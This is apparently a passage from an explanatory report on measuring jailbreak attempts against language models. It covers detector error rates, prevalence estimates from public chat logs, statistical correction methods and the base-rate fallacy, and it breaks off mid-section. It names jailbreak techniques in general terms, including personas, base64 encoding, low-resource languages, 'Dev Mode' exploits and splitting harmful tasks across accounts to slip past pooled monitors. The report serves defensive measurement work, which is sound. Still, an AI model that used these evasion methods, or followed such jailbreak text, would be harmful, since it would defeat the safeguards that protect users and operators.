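# How the share of jailbreak attempts in traffic affects language-model defences and detectors

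## What is jailbreak traffic, and which numbers describe a defence against it?

A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to make a large language model produce output its developer wants it to withhold, such as working instructions for a crime. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and many also place filters around the model. A company that offers a model to the public receives jailbreak attempts mixed in with ordinary requests. The jailbreak share, π, is the fraction of requests in a given stretch of traffic that are jailbreak attempts. Statisticians call it the base rate or prevalence. The company does not choose π and seldom knows it exactly, but some of the figures people quote for a defence depend on it, and some defences change their behaviour according to the traffic they receive.

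### Attempts, harmful requests and successes

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems as a prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Because this definition depends on intent, a prompt that the model refuses is still a jailbreak attempt. For example, a user can order the model to open its reply with an agreeable phrase, give it a persona that has no rules, encode the request in base64, translate it into a language that the safety training hardly covered, or build up to the request over several innocent-looking turns.

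A plain harmful request has no such disguise. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, expresses the difference as a formula. The attacker starts from a harmful prompt P_harm that the model would normally refuse and applies a transformation T to get the jailbreak prompt, P_j = T(P_harm). The model answers P_j, and the jailbreak succeeds if a judge, usually a program, finds that the answer fulfils P_harm. The judge ignores P_j because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. Some researchers also send P_harm unaltered and record how often the model complies. This baseline rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses, helps show how much of an attack's success comes from the disguise.

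*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits the prompt into an exploit, the text that fools the model, and a payload, the harmful question. "Dev Mode v2", a popular exploit of 2023, tells the model it is running in developer mode and ends with a blank for the user's question. People can share and reuse such exploits. A detector may react to the exploit, the payload or both.

A jailbreak technique can also be used on a harmless request. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) therefore sorts prompts separately by how harmful their content is and how adversarial their form is. The training data in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) cover all four combinations of these properties. They include harmless questions in jailbreak wording so that a model trained on them does not learn to refuse everything that looks odd. If a jailbreak attempt is defined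 by its purpose, a novelist's elaborate role-play counts as one only if the novelist wants to get around a restriction. However, a detector receives only the text, so it can only estimate the purpose.

Benign traffic here means every request that is not a jailbreak attempt. A plain harmful request, made without any jailbreak, therefore counts as benign even though the model should refuse it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters for language models, avoids this problem by counting false alarms only among queries with no malicious content. The worked example below does the same and contains no plain harmful requests.

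### Where a defence can act

Wang and colleagues sort these filters, or guardrails, by when they act. Some check the prompt before the model processes it. An early method measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a language model, and so detects attacks that end in a string of gibberish. Others work while the model is computing its answer, for instance by inspecting its internal activations. The rest check the finished answer, which gives them more information, but by then the system has already used the time and computation needed to write it.

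Guardrails are only one part of a defence against jailbreaks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) counts six stages. The first is the training that teaches the model to refuse, and others include rewriting the prompt or revising the answer. NIST also includes the company's later work of reviewing logs and banning accounts.

An attack succeeds only if the guardrail lets it through and the model complies, so this report distinguishes detectors from defences. A detector scores a request or a response and flags it when the score passes a threshold. A defence is the whole system that keeps jailbreaks from succeeding, whether or not it includes a detector.

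### Four outcomes on 1,000 requests

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 requests are jailbreak attempts, so π = 10%. The detector flags 90 of the attempts and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 benign requests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Benign requests | 9 (false positives) | 891 (true negatives) | 900 |
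| Total | 99 | 901 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of attempts that the detector flags: 90/100 = 90%.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of benign requests that it flags: 9/900 = 1%.
- Precision is the fraction of flagged requests that really are attempts: 90/99, or about 91%.
- Accuracy is the fraction of all requests that the detector labels correctly: (90 + 891)/1,000 = 98.1%.

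The other two numbers describe the whole defence, so they depend on the model's own refusals as well as the counts in the table. Suppose the system blocks everything the detector flags and passes the rest to the model. Ten attempts reach the model, which refuses six and complies with four. The attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of attempts that get past the defence, is then 4/100 = 4%. Suppose also that the detector blocks 9 benign requests and the model refuses another 3. The over-refusal rate, the fraction of benign requests that the defended model refuses, is then 12/900, or about 1.3%. ASR would equal 1 − TPR and the over-refusal rate would equal FPR only if the model itself never refused anything.

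The model would probably have refused many of the 90 flagged attempts without the detector. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats TPR as a measure of attack prompts detected, not of harmful outputs prevented. Piet and colleagues require their detector to block every successful jailbreak but allow it to label an unsuccessful attempt either way. Under that rule, the six attempts that the model refused would not count as misses, so the same detector would score better.

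TPR, FPR, ASR and the over-refusal rate are each calculated over one class of request, either the 100 attempts or the 900 benign requests. If twice as many benign requests of the same sort arrived, a detector that judges requests one by one would have the same expected TPR and FPR. Accuracy and precision combine counts from both rows of the table, so they can change with π even when the detector treats every request as before.

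### What an attack success rate counts

Published success rates often use a different unit from the one above. Luo and Han list several versions. One averages over all attempts at each harmful goal, which comes closest to counting requests. Another counts a goal as achieved if any of N attempts succeeds, and a third counts it as achieved if any of several variants of the attack succeeds. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares one-shot testing, which uses a single response per request, with best-of-K testing, which keeps the highest-scoring of up to K candidates.

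These versions of ASR can differ widely. If a defence has the example's 4% rate per request, and we generously assume that repeated tries are independent, a user who tries 25 times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.96²⁵, or about 64%. Because π counts requests, it matches the per-request ASR, but someone worried about a single determined attacker would want the ASR over repeated tries.

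The number of successful attacks also depends on the judge, which decides whether each attack succeeded. *Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the opening words of each response with a list of refusal phrases and counts any response without a match as a successful attack. This method takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it counts a clear refusal in unfamiliar words as a success. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) gives an example of that error and another example in which a language-model judge scores an off-topic reply as a jailbreak.

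Even a perfectly accurate judge needs a criterion for what counts as a successful jailbreak. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes criteria ranging from the model not refusing to its answer being correct, complete and usable. If a model responds with false instructions, the attack succeeds under the loosest criterion but not the strictest. Two success rates are comparable only if they use the same unit, judge and criterion.

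The over-refusal rate has a similar weakness, because it depends on which benign requests the tester picks. Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench consist largely of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They are useful for finding which kinds of harmless requests a model wrongly refuses, but they don't measure how often it refuses requests in ordinary traffic.

### The threshold

Most detectors produce a continuous score, and somebody has to decide how high a score warrants a flag. Tehabsim and colleagues set that threshold from benign prompts alone. They choose a false-positive budget α, score a calibration set C of benign prompts, and put the threshold at the score that only a fraction α of the set exceeds:

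τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C}),

where s(x) is the score of prompt x and Q₁₋α is the (1 − α) quantile. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a budget of 1%, the threshold sits just below the ten highest scores. No jailbreak attempt enters the calculation, and neither does π. How many attempts the detector catches at that setting is something the tester finds out afterwards.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. In the running example it might go like this, again with invented counts:

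| Threshold | Attempts flagged | Benign flagged | TPR | FPR | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 96 | 45 | 96% | 5% | 68% | 95.1% |
| Middle | 90 | 9 | 90% | 1% | 91% | 98.1% |
| High | 70 | 1 | 70% | 0.1% | 99% | 96.9% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low catches 6 more attempts but wrongly flags 36 more ordinary users. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack does and on what happens after a flag, since a silent second check does less harm than a suspended account. The middle threshold has the highest accuracy only because accuracy gives both kinds of mistake the same weight, which hardly any operator would do.

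Researchers often plot TPR against FPR for every possible threshold and report the area under the curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign request, with ties counting half. AUROC does not depend on π either. But a deployed detector uses a single threshold, while AUROC averages over all of them, including ones nobody would use.

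### Fixed detectors, learning defences and pooled monitors

Everything so far assumes a fixed detector, which scores one request at a time, compares the score with a threshold and does not change during use. It gives the same prompt the same verdict whether or not an attack is under way.

A learning defence updates its weights, memory or rules from the traffic it receives. One example is TIM, by Yu and colleagues, which appends a specially trained token to the end of each exchange and feeds the model's internal representation of that token to a small classifier that detects jailbreaks. When the classifier flags one, TIM stores the prompt with a refusal and fine-tunes part of the model on the stored pairs. It mixes in ordinary questions and answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything, and it also keeps training the classifier. Piet and colleagues retrain only the detector,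 using labels that the detector itself assigned to recent prompts. In both designs, earlier verdicts, including mistaken ones, influence later ones. An otherwise fixed detector is also a learning defence, in a limited sense, if its operator keeps resetting its threshold from live traffic.

A pooled monitor groups related requests across users and judges the group. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed for attackers who split a harmful task among many accounts so that each piece looks innocent. An ordinary monitor first gives every request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. It adds the request to the nearest cluster of earlier requests from all accounts, or opens a new cluster if none is close enough. If the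 request looks suspicious on its own, or its cluster has accumulated enough suspicious material, a second language model reads the request alongside related earlier ones and allows or refuses it.

Such a monitor also stores past traffic, but it uses that record as evidence about a group, while a learning defence changes how it judges the next request. The monitor's error rates are also measured in different units. Brown and colleagues count an attack campaign as caught once the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests, and they compute FPR over benign conversations, so their figures are not directly comparable with a per-request TPR and FPR.

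Changing π does not change a fixed detector's verdict on any given request, only the mix of requests it flags. π could affect what a learning defence learns and how fast. It could also affect how much related evidence a pooled monitor finds in a cluster and how much benign material surrounds that evidence.

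## How much real traffic is jailbreak attempts, and why is the share unknown?

Researchers have found between about 3 and 18 jailbreak attempts per 1,000 requests in chat logs from 2023 and early 2024. A much looser definition gives about 50 per 1,000 conversations. Nearly all of these logs come from free public chatbots. The large providers hold the traffic that would give a better estimate, but Piet and colleagues point out that privacy restrictions keep outside researchers from testing on it. Many of the reasons the published figures disagree would also affect a provider's attempt to measure π on its own traffic.

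### Counts from public chat logs

Much of the evidence comes from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million conversations held between April 2023 and the end of April 2024. To gather them, Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave anyone free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in return for permission to publish the chats. Piet and colleagues took the benign prompts for their benchmark from WildChat and had to remove the jailbreaks first. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian pooled WildChat with five other public collections in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025). For *ToxicChat* (2023), Lin, Wang and colleagues instead labelled opening messages to a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot.

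| Source | Traffic | What counts as a jailbreak | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues | 19,704 WildChat prompts from 2023 | Jailbreaks found by hand among prompts that drew a toxic test response | 0.27% of prompts |
| Zhao and colleagues | All of WildChat | Uses of seven well-known jailbreak prompts | 0.37% of user messages |
| Lin and colleagues | 10,166 opening messages, spring 2023 | Messages that researchers judged to be tricking the chatbot | 1.75% of opening messages |
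| Creo and colleagues | 2.2 million conversations | Conversations in which the user's text scores as toxic | 5.0% of conversations |

The first figure is a lower bound. Piet and colleagues sent each WildChat prompt to Mistral, a small open model, and ran OpenAI's moderation filter over the responses. The filter flagged about 1,200. The researchers read the prompts behind those responses, found 54 jailbreaks, and kept the remaining 19,650 prompts as benign, including about 18,500 they had not read. A jailbreak that Mistral refused, or one whose request was only mildly improper, would have stayed among the benign prompts.

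Another of their results gives a rough idea of how many jailbreaks they missed. They ran a monitor that begins with the same kind of filter on their whole benchmark. It caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts and 95.9% of those that drew a harmful response, which implies that about 85% of attempts drew one. At the same rate, the 54 jailbreaks found in WildChat would mean a total of about 64, or 0.32% of prompts. However, the researchers had attached openly harmful questions to most of the benchmark's jailbreaks, and real users may ask for milder things. If only half of the WildChat jailbreaks drew a flagged response, the share would be 0.55%.

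Zhao and colleagues counted only seven prompts, yet their share is higher than Piet and colleagues', which may be because the two papers define jailbreaks differently. Piet and colleagues study universal jailbreaks, which work with any harmful question, and when they cleaned another dataset they removed role-play stories written to get explicit text. Three of the seven WildChat prompts, Narotica, NsfwGPT and EroticaChan, account for two thirds of the 9,845 uses. Without them the share falls to 0.13%. Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether a "use" is a message or a conversation. If it is a conversation, the seven prompts appear in 0.95% of conversations.

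Four researchers labelled ToxicChat, marking a message as a jailbreak if the user was deliberately trying to trick the chatbot into toxic output with harmless-looking text. That is close to the definition used here, so 1.75% is probably the best of the four figures for the traffic it covers. But to save work, the researchers left unread 4,668 of the first 7,599 messages, which Perspective, an automated toxicity filter, had screened out as harmless. A trial suggested that this screening would lose only 1 toxic message in 48, but it did not measure the loss for jailbreaks, and Perspective caught only 1.2% of those at its recommended threshold. The researchers screened at a far lower threshold and used GPT-4 to recheck the messages set aside, so the loss may well be small.

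Creo and colleagues define a jailbreak by its outcome, because intent is hard to measure in real logs. They count a conversation as a successful jailbreak if the user's text and the chatbot's text both score above 0.5 for toxicity, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's text does. That gives 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures. Under this rule, a user who only insults the chatbot counts as a failed jailbreaker. The rule may also miss a politely worded role-play that extracts dangerous instructions. Measuring toxicity instead of jailbreaks can change the estimate a lot. Lin and colleagues found 7.1% of messages toxic, about four times the share they considered jailbreaks.

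Even the measured share of toxic messages depends on the tool. In WildChat, a classifier called Detoxify flagged 8.1% of user messages and OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 6.1%, but only 3.7% were flagged by both.

The share also depends on the product. With the same OpenAI filter, Zhao and colleagues found that 6.1% of user messages were toxic in WildChat, 3.1% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large set of public chats, and 0.2% in ShareGPT, a set of conversations that users chose to share. WildChat's users needed no account. A company whose customers sign in with a work address and pay monthly could see a very different share from any of these, and it can't work out its own share from public logs.

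### Requests, accounts and people

The unit of counting can change even the ranking of jailbreaks. In WildChat, 211 users sent the Narotica prompt 3,903 times, or about 18 times each. "Do Anything Now", an older and more famous jailbreak, had 531 users but only 2,337 uses. Narotica is the bigger problem if one counts requests, and Do Anything Now if one counts people. (Zhao and colleagues identify users by internet address, so these numbers are approximate.)

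A survey of chatbot users gives a much larger number. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports that 168 men and 60 women had tried to jailbreak a chatbot. Its percentages imply a sample of about 900, so roughly a quarter had tried it. Many did it to explore the limits, for entertainment, or to get information the chatbot had refused to give. Such a large share of users is compatible with a very small π. If a quarter of users each make one attempt in every 500 requests and the rest make none, the jailbreak share is 0.05%.

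Automation can raise the share, however, because it lets one person send many requests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paid people to attack its newest safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that they made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours of work, or nearly two a minute.

If a service receives a million requests a day and 2,000 of them are jailbreak attempts, π is 0.2%. One script that sends an attempt every ten seconds adds 8,640 a day and raises π to about 1.1%, while adding only one account to those involved in jailbreaking. An operator who wants to know how many users are hostile should therefore count accounts, but the precision of a detector that judges single requests depends on π.

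### What developers publish

In a study published by Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues ran their safeguard silently on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The safeguard covers only material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so attempts to get erotica or malware would not be counted. The 0.05% also includes false alarms.

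The 0.05% flag rate puts an upper limit on the share of requests that are weapons-related jailbreak attempts. Correctly flagged requests cannot exceed all flagged requests, so this share is at most 0.05% divided by the true positive rate (TPR). The limit is 0.053% if the TPR is 95%, and 0.1% if it is 50%. Anthropic does not report a TPR on live traffic.

The flag rate also depends a good deal on the detector. Cunningham and colleagues list production flag rates between 0.036% and 0.073% for four versions of the system, and the version that Anthropic described in 2025 flagged 0.38%. In the newest version, a lightweight first stage passes 5.5% of traffic to a more thorough second stage. If each of these numbers were treated as the share of jailbreak attempts, the highest estimate would be more than 100 times the lowest.

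Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans. It reports banning 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, July 2026).

The eightfold rise in bans does not show that jailbreaking rose eightfold, because the bans cover every kind of violation. The two 2025 editions mention only breaches of the usage policy, whereas the 2026 editions also list breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries may use Claude. Better enforcement would also raise the count. Without the total number of accounts, or the number of requests each banned account sent, the figures cannot be converted into a share of accounts or traffic.

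Developers' safety tests don't show how common jailbreak attempts are in real traffic. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking on conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use, and it chose cases that earlier models had handled badly. In the model's system card, which reports the safety results, OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

### Why the share moves

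Jailbreaks spread when users copy them. Zhao and colleagues found that many jailbreak prompts in WildChat were exact copies of text circulating online. JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 into 2024, let visitors vote for the prompts that worked and listed the most popular first. A prompt at the top of such a list can reach many users within days.

Piet and colleagues built this process into their benchmark. They assumed that novices pick a jailbreak in proportion to its votes, and that experienced users pick one in proportion to how fast its votes are growing. But they drew ten jailbreaks for every day of the ten months, regardless of how active the site was. The benchmark can therefore show how the kinds of jailbreak change, which a later section covers, but most of it keeps the daily number constant. Jailbreaks make up 17% of the benchmark (3,900, alongside 19,650 benign prompts),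 but this figure doesn't indicate their share of real traffic.

π probably also depends on how new the model and its users are. In the survey, very recent and very long-term users jailbreak more often than other users, so a launch that brings in many newcomers might raise π for a while. The messages Lin and colleagues studied come from the first two weeks of the Vicuna demo, which could be one reason their share of jailbreak attempts is high.

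An update to an existing model can raise or lower π. When a favourite prompt stops working, π falls if users give up and rises if they try many variants instead. In WildChat, the share of toxic replies fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models on June 27, 2023.

Organised activity comes in bursts. One hacking conference, DEF CON 2024, produced 72,050 of the conversations that Creo and colleagues analysed. Most of the event conversations they inspected by hand were not jailbreak attempts, and they suspect that many of these users were exploring the system before an attack.

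Criminal markets may produce bursts too, although the evidence comes from companies that sell security services. Group-IB counted 251 dark web forum posts seeking or offering jailbreaks by the end of September 2025, almost twice as many as in all of 2024. It also describes a subscription service that supplies reusable jailbreak templates. Bitsight, which followed forums and Telegram channels from July 2025 to July 2026, saw users experiment with automatic retries and sending the same prompt to several models. Neither company measured how many requests resulted.

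π also changes with the amount of benign traffic. If the 2,000 daily attempts in the example above continue over a weekend while total traffic drops from 1,000,000 to 400,000 requests a day, the share rises from 0.2% to 0.5%.

Creo and colleagues found less change over time when they tracked WildChat by month, with the toxicity of users' messages staying roughly constant. But a monthly average can hide a burst of a few days, and toxicity is a poor measure of jailbreaking, as their own labels illustrate. The result is evidence against a large, lasting trend in what those users typed during that year, though we can infer little from it about a provider's traffic in 2026.

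More recent evidence is indirect. Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026. The agency attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers who run an open model on their own computers send nothing to a commercial provider and may not need a jailbreak. Requests made through resold access do reach a provider, possibly spread over many accounts. The rise in attacks could therefore increase the jailbreak share at one company and leave it unchanged at another.

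### Estimating the share from the flag rate

A provider can see its detector's flag rate, the fraction of all requests that the detector flags. Flags come from two sources. A fraction π of requests are attempts, and the detector flags them at the TPR. The remaining 1 − π are benign, and it flags them at the FPR:

flag rate = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

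Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests that sometimes give the wrong result in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test* (1978). It works whenever the TPR exceeds the FPR and both are known for the traffic being measured.

The second condition is the hard one when π is small. Suppose that a detector has a TPR of 95% and flags 1.1% of requests. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the FPR:

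| FPR | Estimated jailbreak share |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.11% |
| 1.1% | 0 |
| 1.2% | −0.11% |

A share can't be negative, so in practice one would report zero and suspect that the FPR is wrong. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the FPR shifts the estimate by slightly more than 0.1 points, which here is as large as the share being estimated. The TPR matters much less. With an FPR of 1.0%, assuming a TPR of 80% instead of 95% would change the estimate from 0.11% to 0.13%.

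An error of that size in the FPR is easy to make. If the provider tests the detector on 10,000 benign prompts and gets 100 false alarms, the measured FPR is 1%. Chance alone gives that estimate a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, so the true FPR could easily be 0.9% or 1.1%. To reduce the standard error to 0.01 percentage points, the provider would need about a million benign prompts.

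It would also have to know that they are benign. If it treats a million requests from last month's traffic as all benign, any flagged jailbreak attempts among them are counted as false alarms. The measured FPR is then last month's flag rate, and if nothing has changed since, the estimated share of attempts this month is exactly zero.

Plain harmful requests count as benign traffic, but many detectors flag some of them, which causes another error. In ToxicChat, about 5% of messages are toxic but contain no jailbreak. A detector that flags a fifth of these messages gets one percentage point of its flag rate from them. If the provider measures the FPR only on recipes and homework questions, the formula will attribute that point to jailbreak attempts.

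Three adjustments help. The first is to estimate changes instead of levels. If TPR and FPR stay constant, subtracting the equation for one week from that for the next gives

change in π = change in flag rate / (TPR − FPR).

A rise in the flag rate from 1.1% to 1.6% then means a rise in π of about 0.53 points, whether the FPR is 0.9% or 1.1%. The provider learns that the share of jailbreak attempts has increased, even though it doesn't know what the share was to start with.

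The provider can also use a stricter threshold for the estimate than for blocking. At the high threshold in the earlier example, the TPR is 70% and the FPR is 0.1%. With a true share of 0.11%, the flag rate would be about 0.17%. If the provider misjudges this FPR by a tenth, as in the table above, the estimate stays between 0.09% and 0.12%. Missing more attempts is acceptable here because the formula corrects for misses as long as the TPR is roughly right.

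The remaining option is to have people read a sample of the flagged requests. This measures precision directly, and the share follows without any need for the FPR:

π = flag rate × precision / TPR.

Piet and colleagues' filter flagged about 6.1% of WildChat prompts, and 4.5% of those were jailbreaks, or about 0.27% of all prompts. This is a lower bound because they didn't divide by the filter's true positive rate, which would account for the jailbreaks it missed.

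The TPR is hard to measure on real traffic because nobody sees the attempts that the detector missed. A second detector allows a rough check, with a method ecologists use to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second. In WildChat, one tool flagged 8.12% of messages as toxic, another flagged 6.05%, and both flagged 3.73%. This gives an estimated total of 8.12% × 6.05% / 3.73%, or about 13%, compared with the 10.5% that at least one tool flagged. The method assumes that every flag is correct and that the tools miss messages independently. The second assumption rarely holds for jailbreaks, because a disguise that gets past one detector often gets past another, and the true total would then be higher than the estimate.

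### Black-box shift estimation

Lipton, Wang and Smola generalised the calculation to any number of classes in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). Their method, black-box shift estimation, needs only the detector's outputs on a labelled set of older requests and a large unlabelled set of new ones.

From the labelled set one builds a table C, in which each entry is the fraction of requests that belong to class j and that the detector assigns to class i. From the new traffic one takes μ, the fraction of requests that the detector assigns to each class. The unknowns are the weights w, the factors by which each class has become more or less common. They satisfy

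C w = μ, so w = C⁻¹ μ.

Suppose half of the labelled set are jailbreak attempts, and the detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. Flagged attempts then make up 47.5% of the set, and flagged benign requests make up 0.5%. If the detector flags 1.1% of new traffic, the equations give a weight of about 0.0021 for attempts. Multiplying that weight by the attempts' 50% share of the labelled set gives an estimated share of 0.11% in new traffic. Rogan and Gladen's formula gives the same answer, because the two methods are identical when there are only two classes.

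The general version is useful when the detector can sort requests into more than two classes. For example, a provider could treat plain harmful requests as a third class so that they aren't counted as jailbreak attempts. The method needs labelled examples of every class that occurs in the new traffic, and the detector must respond differently enough to each class for the table to have an inverse. The detector doesn't have to be accurate, but the more similar its responses to two classes are, the more the method magnifies small errors in the table.

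The method assumes what statisticians call label shift, meaning that the proportions of the classes may change but the distribution of requests within each class must stay the same. A similar assumption is plausible for flu tests. More patients have flu in winter, but its symptoms are much the same as in summer, so a test that caught 95% of cases in July should catch about 95% in January.

Piet and colleagues make a weaker assumption: a given prompt keeps its label, but the mix of prompts and the share of jailbreaks can both change. That is enough for training a detector, but it does not justify this estimate, because the true and false positive rates can change even when every prompt keeps its label.

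The label-shift assumption is most likely to fail when the operator most needs the estimate. The jailbreak share often rises because one new prompt has become popular, which also changes the distribution of attempts. Suppose π is 0.1% and attempts using a new prompt raise it to 0.5%, but the detector catches only a fifth of the new attempts. The flag rate rises from 1.09% to 1.17%, and an operator that still assumes a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% would estimate π at 0.18%.

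A change in benign traffic can cause the opposite error. If new customers in an unusual line of work raise the false positive rate from 1.0% to 1.2% while the true share stays at 0.11%, the estimate triples to 0.32%.

Anthropic's figures include a case where error rates did not carry over from a public dataset to production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two early systems so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's production traffic, one flagged 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Using the WildChat rate as the false-positive rate would have given a negative estimate of the jailbreak share for both systems.

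## What happens to a fixed detector's accuracy and precision when the share changes?

We assume that a fixed detector's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same when the jailbreak share, π, changes. This is often untrue of real traffic, as the next section describes, but it lets us isolate the effect of π.

### Two formulas and a table

A fraction π of requests are jailbreak attempts, and the detector labels a fraction TPR of them correctly. The remaining 1 − π are benign, and it labels a fraction 1 − FPR of them correctly. Adding the two gives

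accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR).

Dividing the correct flags, π × TPR, by the flag rate from the previous section gives

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Here are both formulas applied to a million requests, for a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. The last column gives the accuracy of a detector that never flags anything.

| Jailbreak share | Attempts flagged | Benign requests flagged | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
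|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 of 500,000 | 5,000 | 99% | 97.00% | 50.00% |
| 10% | 95,000 of 100,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 98.60% | 90.00% |
| 1% | 9,500 of 10,000 | 9,900 | 49% | 98.96% | 99.00% |
| 0.1% | 950 of 1,000 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 99.00% | 99.90% |
| 0.01% | 95 of 100 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 99.00% | 99.99% |

In the last three rows nearly all the traffic is benign, so the number of false alarms hardly changes, while the number of correct flags falls tenfold from each row to the next. Precision therefore falls almost in proportion to π once attempts are rare.

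Accuracy rises as attempts become rarer because it is a weighted average of two success rates, and this detector does better with benign requests (99%) than with attempts (95%). A detector that did better with attempts would lose accuracy, and one with equal rates would keep the same accuracy. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 cases and a classifier that gets 60% of each class right. When the number of positive cases drops from 10 to 5, accuracy stays at 60% but precision falls from 60% to 33%.

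A detector that never flags anything classifies every benign request correctly and every attempt incorrectly, so its accuracy is 1 − π. At a share of 0.1%, that is 99.9%, which is higher than the accuracy of the detector in the table. Subtracting 1 − π from a detector's accuracy leaves π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR, which is positive only if correct flags outnumber false ones. A detector is therefore more accurate than one that flags nothing exactly when its precision is above 50%. The detector in the table falls short of this at any share below about 1.04%, although it catches 95% of attempts.

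An unflagged request is less likely to be a jailbreak attempt when attempts are rarer. At a share of 50%, 25,000 of the 520,000 unflagged requests are attempts, or 4.8%. At a share of 0.1%, about 1 in 20,000 unflagged requests is an attempt.

In every row, the detector has a 1% chance of flagging an ordinary request, but the operator can conclude less from a flag as the share of attempts falls. At a share of 10%, a flagged request is very likely an attempt. At 0.1%, false alarms outnumber correct flags by more than ten to one, and an operator who suspended the sender of every flagged request could suspend mostly innocent people.

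### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models. Intrusion detection systems read a network's logs and raise an alarm when the activity looks like a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that false alarms are the limiting factor in the performance of such systems. An expanded journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, appeared in August 2000.

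The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of interpreting a test result without considering how common the condition is. In Axelsson's first example, a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a test is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick.

Axelsson then imagines a small site whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, would account for 2 records in every 100,000. If the system caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on 1 benign event in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. At a TPR of 70%, precision would still be 58%. But if the FPR rose to 1 in 1,000, precision would fall to about 2% even with perfect detection, and the site would have about 100 false alarms a day and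 at most two real ones.

Axelsson presents these inputs as assumptions. The argument also depends on the claim that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will learn to ignore them all. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in computer security and relied on research in power stations, paper mills and ships. That research seemed to show that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

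In the 2000 journal version, Axelsson compared the requirement with published results for intrusion detectors of the time. Several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close, including the best entrant in an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, although it was unclear whether they would do as well in the field. These results made Axelsson's conclusion more cautious. In 1999 he had doubted that even systems with predefined rules could reach the required rate, but he now considered this unproven either way.

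In *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, Stamp (2022) trained classifiers to recognise when attackers misuse programs that come with Windows. The classifiers averaged 99.4% accuracy and 99.8% precision in testing, but on a live stream of commands from many clients they raised far more false alarms than Stamp expected. Stamp attributes this to the base-rate fallacy, which is plausible because a false-positive rate of only 0.2% yields 2,000 false alarms per million benign commands. But unfamiliar benign commands may also have raised the false-positive rate itself, and one would need that rate on the live stream to distinguish the two explanations.

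### How low does the FPR have to be?

Solving the precision formula for the FPR gives the highest rate that still achieves a chosen precision p:

FPR = TPR × π/(1 − π) × (1 − p)/p.

For a detector with a TPR of 95%, the limits are:

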